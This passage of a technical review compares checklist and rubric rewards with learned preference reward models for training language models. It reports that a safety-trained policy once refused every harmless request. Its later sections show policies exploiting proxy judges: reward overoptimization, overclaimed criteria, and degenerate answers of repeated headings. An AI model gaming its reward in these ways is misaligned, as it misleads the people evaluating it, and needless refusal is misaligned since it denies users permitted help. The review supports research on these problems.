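| IFEval, mean of four measures | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| InFoBench, requirements met | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 48.4 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
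| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 |

The first three benchmarks test whether an answer obeys explicit constraints. FollowBench adds constraints to an instruction level by level, and the table shows its hard satisfaction rate, which counts an answer only if it meets all of them. IFEval mostly tests format. (The paper gives Skywork's IFEval average as 76.0, but its four scores average 76.4.) On FollowBench and IFEval, training with either learned reward model made the policy worse, while training with the checklist improved it. The IFEval gain is only 1.3 points, and Viswanathan and colleagues say that slight differences on this benchmark are probably noise. On InFoBench, all three signals helped, and the checklist beat ArmoRM by 0.6 points.

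FollowBench also sorts its constraints by type. The checklist helped most with *content* constraints, which narrow what an open-ended answer should cover, for example by asking it to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. The satisfaction rate on these rose from 60.0 to 66.4 percent with the checklist and fell to 52.8 percent with Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a checklist makes the policy attend to the whole instruction.

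On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a judge model compares whole answers with those of a reference model. Skywork's policy beat the checklist policy on both, and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval (44.8 to 36.2). Length accounts for some of that margin, since AlpacaEval's correction for length cuts it from 8.6 points to 4.4 (41.5 to 37.1). ArmoRM's policy was also ahead of the checklist policy after the correction. Correcting Arena-Hard for style widened Skywork's lead from 0.5 points to 1.9. A learned preference for long or heavily formatted answers therefore can't explain all of these leads.

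The checklist was the only signal that improved the policy on all five benchmarks, which is the paper's main claim. This claim holds for a model already trained to follow instructions. When the researchers started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B instead, checklist training raised the FollowBench rate from 38.8 to 51.7, but training the model to imitate the answers in WildChat raised the rate to 55.8.

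DPO used only answers the starting policy had written, so the experiment compares the two signals as sources of labels. It doesn't show what would happen if a policy kept generating new answers while being optimized against either reward for thousands of steps.

### Why the less accurate judge often trained a better policy

RewardBench is a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores that answer higher. By this measure, the checklist looks clearly worse than Skywork and ArmoRM. Its accuracy on safety was 71.4 percent, compared with 93.0 for Skywork and 90.5 for ArmoRM. On reasoning it scored 88.5, while the other two scored above 97. It never scored higher than Skywork, and it scored higher than ArmoRM only on difficult chat prompts, by 80.7 to 76.8.

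Some of this reversal comes from what the tests cover, since none of the five benchmarks for the trained policies measures safety, the checklist's weakest category. The researchers also wrote the RewardBench checklists without looking at candidate answers, which they did look at when writing the checklists for the main training run.

Skywork is also weak at judging whether answers follow precise instructions, which its overall accuracy hides. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. One category tests precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The Skywork model from the checklist experiment got 40.3 percent of these right, where guessing would get 25, although it scored above 93 percent on safety and on recognizing off-topic answers. IFEval and FollowBench also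 test precise instructions, so it is less surprising that Skywork's labels made the policy worse on them.

More generally, a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can be a poor guide to how well it works in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues examined two uses of a reward model separately. In the first, best-of-N sampling, a fixed policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

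In the second, they trained a policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models, and accuracy predicted the results much less well. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but all the decent ones, with scores from 49.8 to 68.5, gave about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These had started from a different model than the policy had, or had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a top reward model's training recipe on their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

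The learned reward models may have been at a disadvantage in the checklist experiment because they don't share a lineage with the policy. Skywork is built on Google's Gemma 2 and ArmoRM on Meta's Llama 3, while the policy and the checklist judge both belong to the Qwen2.5 family. It is unknown whether a shared lineage matters as much for DPO as for PPO.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain mathematically how an accurate reward can train badly. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. They measure this by the *reward variance*, the variance of r(x,y) over answers that the current policy writes to a prompt:

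Var[r(x,y)] = ½ · E[(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))²]

Here y and y′ are two independent samples from the policy. Suppose one reward model scores three equally likely answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Both models rank the answers identically, but the second model's scores have 2,500 times the variance.

When the variance is small, the policy gradient is small too. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance over the training prompts at the start. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time increases tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy, so even a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve a policy. GRPO standardizes the scores within a group, so the argument applies less directly to it than to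 methods that use the raw differences.

One experiment compared several rewards for training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using ArmoRM's scores as the reference. Five of the rewards came from reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers by other models. A sixth ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did, but with scores closer together. The policy improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward than with the less accurate ones. In the first few epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM itself.

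After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the policy's improvement on the reference score, while accuracy on other models' answers had a correlation of −0.51. The comparison covers only a handful of rewards, including one built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, and Razin and colleagues caution that the correlation with accuracy would not always be negative. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because less accurate proxy rewards stop improving the policy sooner and may start to make it worse.

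The variance argument does not apply to the checklist experiment, since DPO uses only the label for which answer won. Another finding from the same paper might apply. The reward model trained entirely on other models' answers was right on 76 percent of pairs written by other models, but only 59 percent of pairs written by the policy. RewardBench consists of other models' answers, while the DPO pairs came from the policy under training. Skywork's lead on the benchmark may therefore have been smaller, or absent, on the pairs it labelled for training.

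### An earlier comparison on safety

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI compared written rules with human preference labels. They wanted a model to refuse dangerous requests briefly and politely without refusing harmless ones. They broke the desired behaviour into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it uses judgmental language". Rules then specified which combinations were ideal and which were unacceptable for each type of request. For example, an apology with a clear refusal is ideal when someone asks for malware, but unacceptable when someone asks for a summary of a news story about crime.

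The judge's probability for each proposition, together with the probabilities of the combined classes such as "ideal", became the features φ of a linear score, which the researchers added to an ordinary preference reward:

total reward = r(x,y) + Σ w(i)·φ(i)

The preference reward model r was trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. There were 18 to 23 features, depending on the type of request. To set the weights w, the researchers generated about 6,700 sets of four answers, ranked each set by the rules, and fitted the weights so that the total reward reproduced the ranking. The weights were therefore also learned from comparisons, but the rules determined which answer won. The fit took a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the wording of the judge's prompts.

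For the main baseline, annotators who already knew the safety policy rated four answers to each safety prompt, and a preference reward model learned from their ratings. Another baseline had no safety data at all. Researchers who did not know which model had written which answer then judged the three policies:

| Safety signal | Answers without disallowed content (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) | F1 |
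|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only) | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human preference data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The policy trained with rules has the highest F1, although its lead over the helpful-only policy is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. F1 also favours permissive policies, since it ranks a policy with no safety data above one trained on human safety labels. About four fifths of the prompts in this evaluation were harmless requests. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, rated as safe 98.8 percent of answers from the policy trained on human data, 95.2 percent from the one trained with rules and 85.7 percent from the one trained with neither. A developer who considers a harmful answer much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably choose to train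 on the human data.

The human baseline's first policy refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparisons, in which refusals were the better answer three times as often as they were the worse one. Annotators had followed their instructions, which did not say how often to include a bad refusal. Safety data made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training data, but the imbalance was still enough to cause the problem. The researchers fixed it by manually adding refusals as low-ranked answers. Rules do not depend on this balance, because they penalize a needless refusal whenever the policy writes one.

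Rules also used human labour more efficiently. When Mu and colleagues trained a medium-sized policy on only 518 answers from the human safety data, it scored an F1 of 81.5 on their automated evaluation, compared with 85.7 for all the human data and 94.1 for rules. The comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets. The automated evaluation also checks the same propositions as the training reward, so it can share that reward's errors.

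The method needed a large judge to work. The smallest model tested judged 44 percent of the hand-labelled propositions correctly, which is worse than chance. The next two scored 68 and 75 percent, and the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4, scored 94 percent. With smaller judges, the policy refused more harmless requests.

Because the preference reward stayed in the sum, the experiment compares two ways of adding safety to a learned reward and does not test whether rules could replace one. Mu and colleagues came closer to testing this in a variant that dropped the preference score on safety prompts, and needless refusals rose slightly. They expected rules to be harder to apply to tasks such as essay writing, where the criteria for quality are difficult to state explicitly.

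### Comparisons from 2026

Later work has narrowed the accuracy gap found in the checklist experiment. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a rubric written by GPT-5 with code checks and an overall rating. With a 35-billion-parameter judge, this hybrid scored 85.1 on RewardBench 2, compared with 80.0 for the judge alone and 84.1 for a newer Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. The differences by category still follow the earlier pattern, with the hybrid ahead of the Skywork model on precise instructions (71.0 to 66.2) and behind on safety (92.2 to 96.7). The Skywork model still led on another benchmark, RM-Bench, by 92.8 to 91.1.

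In *Open Rubric System* (2026), Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba replaced a scalar reward model with a rubric-guided judge during reinforcement learning and reported steady gains on later tests of the policy. For each pair of answers, the judge identifies how the two differ and then writes new criteria. It gives a mark from −2 to 2 on each criterion to show which answer is better, and a weighted average of the marks gives the preference. During training, the judge compares each sampled answer with one drawn at random from the same group. This avoids absolute scoring, which Jia and colleagues consider a weak point of ordinary rubric scores.

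Their result is hard to credit to written criteria alone, because the method also compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. They refined the general guidelines for writing criteria by searching for the version that best agreed with about 2,000 human preference labels, using a judge with 235 billion parameters. So the method uses a very large model and some of the same kind of information that a preference reward model learns from.

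*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the experimental control that these comparisons need. It changes only the judge and holds the policy, data, optimizer, aggregation rule, number of steps and final evaluator constant. One judge is an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out a verdict on each criterion, and the other is a small classifier that reads the verdict from a frozen model's internal state. Both check the same kind of rubric. Adding a preference reward model of matched size as a third judge would separate the effect of written criteria from that of a stronger judge.

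### Other differences between the rivals

The checklist judge had 72 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as Skywork and nine times as many as ArmoRM. Size alone does not explain its advantage, because training with the same judge but no checklist lowered the policy's scores on all three constraint benchmarks. Training the policy to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model's answers directly also lowered those scores. But a checklist may only help when the judge is large. No test paired a checklist with a judge of 8 or 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's results with small judges suggest that this combination could work poorly.

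The checklist judge also used far more computation than a preference reward model, since it scored each answer 25 times on every criterion, while a reward model scores each answer once. Grading the answers took about 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, while the DPO training took about three. Using five samples instead of 25 cut grading to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, though the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

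The checklists also contained information that the learned models did not have, because a strong model had written them after seeing several candidate answers to each instruction. Skywork and ArmoRM were used as released, having been trained on other data, and were not retrained on WildChat. Viswanathan and colleagues report that when the checklist writer saw only the instruction, the FollowBench rate was 72.8 instead of 75.3, and all four IFEval measures fell below those of the untrained policy. InFoBench hardly changed, at 84.3. The claim that checklist rewards improve every benchmark therefore depends on showing the checklist writer candidate answers.

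The benchmarks also resemble the rewards. InFoBench splits an instruction into requirements and counts how many an answer meets, FollowBench counts satisfied constraints, and IFEval checks them with code. A checklist made from an instruction scores answers in much the same way. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores come from judging which of two whole answers is better, the same kind of judgment used to train a preference reward model. Each signal did best on the tests closest to its own form, so which one wins depends largely on the choice of benchmarks. Human ratings of the same policies, by people who had seen neither the checklists nor the scores, would be a fairer test.

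ArmoRM scores an answer on several objectives and combines the scores with a mixture-of-experts network, so it is somewhat like a rubric and not a pure Bradley-Terry model. Skywork is therefore the only standard preference reward model in the checklist experiment, and one model's weakness at precise instructions provides little evidence about what a Bradley-Terry model could learn from better data. An experiment on health questions includes a plain Bradley-Terry model.

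## Overoptimization and accuracy among the best answers

The checklist and safety experiments compared policies only at the end of training, so they can't show whether quality had already peaked and begun to fall. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tracked this for preference reward models, using GPT-3 models that are small by current standards. They measured quality with a large reward model that stood in for human raters.

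### The first measured curves

They raised the proxy score with reinforcement learning, using PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling also moves the output distribution away from the starting model's, by a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

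One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the reference. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the reference. With n = 30,000, it picked a pothole, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. The reference model isn't ground truth, since it scored the pothole higher than the sponge. Scores on single prompts vary erratically like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

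Gao and colleagues fitted those curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting policy's reference score set to zero, the reference score is

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b (α and β in the paper) depend on the proxy. A larger a makes the initial gain faster, and a larger b makes it erode sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, quality peaks at a KL of 4 and returns to its starting level at a KL of 16. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak.

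The best-of-n formula was chosen using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning reached the same scores only at a much larger KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted the reference score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak reference score.

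Larger reward models made better proxies. With the training data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, a rose and b fell smoothly under best-of-n as the proxy grew. Under reinforcement learning, b fell but a hardly changed. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the labels little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the reference score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it.

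The policy's size had little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and reference scores was nearly the same.

Since random noise can't explain the fall in quality, Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model keeps rewarding length even where it no longer helps.

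If that is the cause, retraining the reward model on fresh answers should help, and the formula gives an estimate of how much. Suppose developers divide a distance d into k equal stages, retrain before each, and a and b stay the same throughout. The final score is then k times the gain from a stage of length d/k, or

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The last term, b·d·log k, is the benefit of retraining. Gao and colleagues derived this result but left the experiment to others.

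### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* extends the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the reference. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. The evidence is therefore stronger for win rates rising and then falling as KL divergence grows than for the formula's logarithmic term.

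Aouad and colleagues give a reason why quality at first grows with the square root of KL. Suppose the quality of the starting policy's answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then, for any positive number t, a policy with a KL divergence of K from the starting policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 in average quality. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), so a policy can't gain more than that however accurate the reward is. Gaining two standard deviations requires a KL of at least 2, and gaining four requires at least 8.

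Their √log M rule describes how the number of comparisons, M, affects the peak reference score that each proxy reached for n up to 8,192. The 2022 study had found no clean formula for the effect of data. In a harder test, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed a third of them, and the rule still explained about 95 percent of the variation, only slightly less than before. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact form is uncertain. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but left policy training to future work.

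These curves show how far a proxy can be optimized, but they don't distinguish between its errors. Misranking two bad answers may matter much less than misranking two good ones.

### Which errors do the damage

Zhang and colleagues studied this difference with a simple model, which assumes that the true reward of the starting policy's answers is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true reward is therefore a percentile, so an answer at 0.9 is better than 90 percent of what the starting policy writes for that prompt. A policy's expected true reward equals its chance of beating a random answer from the starting policy.

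The model also assumes that the proxy only reorders the answers. A function f converts true reward to proxy reward, and the proxy rewards are uniformly distributed as well. The trained policy is the exact solution of the KL objective, so it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(u/β), where u is the answer's proxy reward. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on β, whatever the errors in f, and the expected true reward is

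∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u)·e^(u/β) du / [β·(e^(1/β) − 1)]

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the answer with proxy reward u. The exponential gives the most weight to the answers with the highest proxy rewards. At β = 0.1, an answer with a proxy reward of 1 has 148 times the weight of one with a proxy reward of 0.5.

Suppose the proxy ranks the bottom half of answers correctly but reverses the top half. An answer just above the median then gets the highest proxy reward, and the best answer gets 0.5. The table compares this proxy with one that reverses only the bottom half.

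| β | KL | Proxy reward | True reward, top half reversed | True reward, bottom half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| approaching 0 | unbounded | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When the proxy reverses the order of the top half of answers, the true reward rises from 0.50 to a peak of about 0.63, then falls back to 0.50 as the policy settles on the median answer. When the proxy reverses the bottom half instead, the true reward approaches 1. The proxy reward and the KL are identical in the two cases, so a developer who watched only those numbers couldn't tell the harmful proxy from the harmless one.

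Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in scoring high-reward answers, and that a reward that ranks those answers correctly is enough to guide training. In their calculations, a proxy reward that correctly ranks only the top 10 percent of answers soon approaches the best possible win rate, even if it misgrades all the others.

The damage depends on how many of the top answers the proxy misranks and how it misranks them. If the proxy reverses the order of only the best tenth of answers, the true reward ends at 0.90, compared with 0.50 when it reverses the top half. Ending at 0.90 looks like a small loss on a percentile scale, but the best answer in ten thousand may be far more useful than the best in ten. If the proxy orders the top half at random, the true reward rises to 0.75 and stays there. So a rubric that gives all strong answers the same score would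 stall training without making the policy worse. The true reward would fall only if the proxy systematically scored the worse of two strong answers higher, or gave a weak answer a top score.

Real proxies also violate the model's assumptions. In the model, two equally good answers always get the same proxy reward, so the reward can't favour the longer one. Rubric scores often tie, so they can't be uniformly distributed as the model assumes.

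### Criteria that separate strong answers

If accuracy among the best answers matters most, the reward has to be built from very good answers, which the starting policy rarely produces. Developers can get such answers from a stronger model, but Zhang and colleagues worry that a preference reward model trained on them will learn to reward the stronger model's style. They argue that a rubric written from the same answers avoids this problem because its criteria refer only to what makes an answer good.

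In this method, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone, with criteria weighted from 1 to 3. It then compares two strong answers and adds or rewrites criteria to capture the differences between them. In the longer version, GPT-4.1 revises the rubric repeatedly, each time using the two answers from a pool that score highest under the current rubric.

Their example is a question about a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, long-term decongestant use, severe chills, double vision when looking sideways, and a congested optic disc. The likely diagnosis is cavernous sinus thrombosis, a clot in a large vein behind the eyes that can follow a facial infection. In two separate answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave this diagnosis, called it an emergency and recommended intravenous antibiotics. Neither answer included the medical disclaimer that the first rubric required, so both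 scored 18 out of 20, and the policy would learn nothing from the tie.

Only one of the answers recommended urgent imaging to confirm the clot. GPT-4.1 added a criterion for this, another for mentioning other cranial nerves that the clot may affect, and a third for avoiding a wrong primary diagnosis. The answer that recommended imaging then scored 25 out of 27, and the other scored 22. The imaging criterion accounts for two points of the difference, and a physician might well insist on it. The third point, for mentioning the other nerves, is harder to justify because the winning answer, at least as the paper prints it, doesn't name them. The losing answer gets no credit for explaining how infection reaches the sinus through the facial veins. The new rubric separates the two answers, but the ranking relies on GPT-4.1's medical judgment alone.

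### The health experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 medical prompts, using GPT-4.1-mini to check the criteria. They then had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's answers on 1,000 other prompts with those of Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's finished model built from the same base. They also scored the trained model on HealthBench.

For comparison, they trained policies against three Bradley-Terry reward models. GPT-4.1 labelled pairs in which both answers came from the starting policy, both came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, or one came from each.

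| Reward | Win rate (%) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, starting policy's answers | 26.8 | 0.304 |
| Bradley-Terry, Gemini answers | 22.4 | 0.280 |
| Bradley-Terry, both sets of pairs | 30.7 | 0.303 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 21.7 | 0.300 |
| Rubric revised with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4 | 0.291 |
| Rubric revised with one Gemini 2.5 Pro pair | 26.5 | 0.316 |
| Rubric revised with four Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs | 31.4 | 0.335 |
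| Rubric revised with four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4 | 0.351 |

A plain rubric did worse than a Bradley-Terry model on win rate and about the same on HealthBench. Its win rate was also lower than that of simple imitation of Gemini's answers, which reached 25.8 percent. Writing the criteria down therefore gave no advantage until GPT-4.1 revised them using strong answers, and the advantage grew with the number and variety of those answers. In finance, the same revisions raised the win rate from 37.2 to 49.6 percent.

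The Bradley-Terry models could use some of the same information. Adding the Gemini pairs raised the win rate by 3.9 points, bringing it close to that of a rubric revised with four pairs, but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues infer that the reward model learned superficial features that a judge rates highly. That is plausible, but HealthBench grades answers by rubric, so it resembles the rubric reward more than the Bradley-Terry reward.

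The Bradley-Terry models could also have been stronger. The researchers trained them on only 5,000 pairs of each kind, with ten passes over the data instead of the usual one. They started from a Llama model while the policy was a Qwen model, and the same kind of mismatch hurt PPO training in the RewardBench 2 experiments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other teams have successfully trained Bradley-Terry models on such answers with far more data, up to 20 million samples. Their case for rubrics is strongest in fields like medicine, where nobody has that much data.

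They also measured how often a rubric picked the same answer as GPT-4.1. On pairs written by the base model, the plain rubric agreed 66.2 percent of the time and the most diverse revision 69.8 percent. On pairs written by the stronger Qwen3-8B, the same two rubrics agreed 40.3 and 47.9 percent of the time, and the rubric revised with four Gemini pairs agreed 49.2 percent. These figures count ties as errors, so a score below 50 percent doesn't mean that a rubric did worse than chance. Still, even the best rubrics failed to identify the preferred answer in about half of the pairs where, according to the theory, accuracy matters most. The rubric with 49.2 percent agreement also trained a slightly worse policy than the one with 47.9 percent. They didn't test the Bradley-Terry models this way, so it is unknown which kind of reward ranks strong answers better.

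GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup, following the synthetic design of 2022, so that disagreement between two models wouldn't obscure the effect of the revisions. The win rate therefore measures how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences, including any mistaken ones.

In longer training runs, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then declined quickly for policies trained on the plain rubric or on a rubric revised with a single pair. With the repeatedly revised, diverse rubrics, quality declined only late in training. This supports the claim that better criteria delay overoptimization. But these runs compared only rubrics, so they don't show whether a rubric delays it longer than a Bradley-Terry model would.

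### Rise and decay on unfamiliar prompts

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the decline of rubric-trained policies more closely in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, whose rubrics average about 30 and 27 criteria respectively. Every 20 training steps, they tested the policy on other prompts with their own rubrics. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, a subset of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, and the science test was 368 prompts from the ResearchQA benchmark.

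Two judges graded every test answer. The *proxy judge*, GPT-4o-mini, also supplied the training reward. The *gold judge*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, served as the reference. It costs 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive to grade every answer in training. The researchers tracked the gold judge's score, the gap between the two judges, and the *overclaim fraction*, the share of criteria that the proxy judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. They also recorded the reward on the training prompts, to check that a remedy didn't simply slow learning.

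In the medical run with 8 billion parameters, both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science, the gold score fell from 67.5 to about 46 percent by step 600. Meanwhile, the proxy judge awarded 95 to 98 percent of the available marks on the training prompts, so the training reward did not reflect the decline.

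Strictness alone can't explain why the gold judge's curve falls while the other rises, because it would lower the whole curve by a constant amount. Yang and colleagues concede that a bias that changes with the policy's style could explain it. However, the answers suggest a real decline. Late in the science run, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. Both judges applied the same test rubrics, so the gap between their scores reflects only disagreement over whether an answer meets a criterion, and neither score would reflect a decline in qualities the rubrics omit.

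### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues suspect that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit. A policy that finds a shortcut to satisfying "well-organized", such as opening every answer with a summary, earns that credit at every step and on every prompt with a similar criterion. Their remedy is based on dropout, an older technique that switches off random units of a neural network during training to keep the network from relying on any one of them. At each step, they remove a random fraction of the criteria and compute the usual normalized weighted sum from the rest.

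GRPO compares the answers to a prompt with each other, so they are all scored on the same shortened rubric, which always keeps at least three criteria. The method needs no extra judge calls because the judge already grades the whole list of criteria in one call. Testing always uses the full rubric.

Before GRPO standardizes the scores, dropping criteria shrinks every answer's average lead over its group by the same proportion, so shortcuts remain as rewarding on average relative to other improvements. However, a lead that depends on few criteria varies more than one spread over many. Suppose two answers each lead their group by one point, one through a single criterion and the other through ten criteria worth a tenth of a point each, and every criterion has an independent 50 percent chance of being dropped. Both leads then average half a point, but the first is always either 1 or 0, with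 a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second has a standard deviation of only 0.16. Broad improvements therefore give the policy a steadier signal than narrow tricks do. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

The table gives the gold score averaged over steps 400 to 600, after the decline had begun.

| Policy and test | No dropout (%) | About 30% dropped (%) | About 50% dropped (%) |
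|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the largest policy, dropping half the criteria also cut the overclaim fraction from 40.4 to 37.2 percent on medicine and from 37.3 to 29.5 percent on science. The reward on the training prompts hardly changed. The gains were largest on demanding criteria. On science, the share of comparison criteria that the gold judge accepted rose from 41.9 to 55.9 percent at step 600. On medicine, the share of communication criteria it accepted rose only from 35.4 to 35.9 percent.

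Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. On science, the largest policy lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Its peak scores were about the same either way, so a developer who can occasionally check the policy with a stronger judge would do better to stop training near the peak. Even without dropout, the policy's best science checkpoint scored 67.5 percent, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is more useful when nobody knows where the peak is. When the researchers extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two passes over the data, the policy with dropout stayed ahead.

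The fraction of criteria dropped also matters. On medicine, dropping 20 to 50 percent gave late scores above the baseline, but dropping 60 percent lowered the score by half a point, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. A version of POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ, also scored below the baseline, at 27.0 percent.

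Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If two criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. They report that gold scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher with this *block dropout* than with ordinary dropout in all six combinations of policy size and subject.

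Nearly all these results come from single training runs, and the researchers repeated only one configuration. With half the criteria dropped, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 26.2 percent on medicine in one run and 23.1 percent in the other. The table reports the first result, a gain of 3 points over the baseline of 23.2. The second is slightly below the baseline. Block dropout's 2.8-point advantage comes from a comparison with this second run, and comparing the two earlier runs would have given a deficit of 1.1 points. The medical gains are therefore no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. The largest policy's gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points on science are about twice that difference, so they are better evidence that dropout helps.

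## How rubric rewards are exploited

The gap Yang and colleagues measured between two judges reflects disagreement over whether answers met the criteria. But a policy can also get worse while meeting more of the criteria, if the rubric omits something that matters. Both problems fit the claim that rubrics only relocate the pressure described by Goodhart's law, but they need different remedies. A better judge makes fewer errors in applying the rubric but can't supply the missing criteria.

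Mahmoud and colleagues measured the judge's errors separately from gaps in the rubric. To find the errors, they kept the rubric fixed and compared the training judge with stronger judges. To find the gaps, they had the stronger judges compare answers first with the rubric and then without it.

### Errors by the judge

Each run trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for five passes over either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-generated rubrics. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. All other settings were the same.

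The reference judgment was the majority vote of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On the untrained policy's answers, the strong judge agreed with this majority on 92 percent of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science, and when it erred, it was usually too lenient. In science, it wrongly accepted 19.8 percent of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4 percent.

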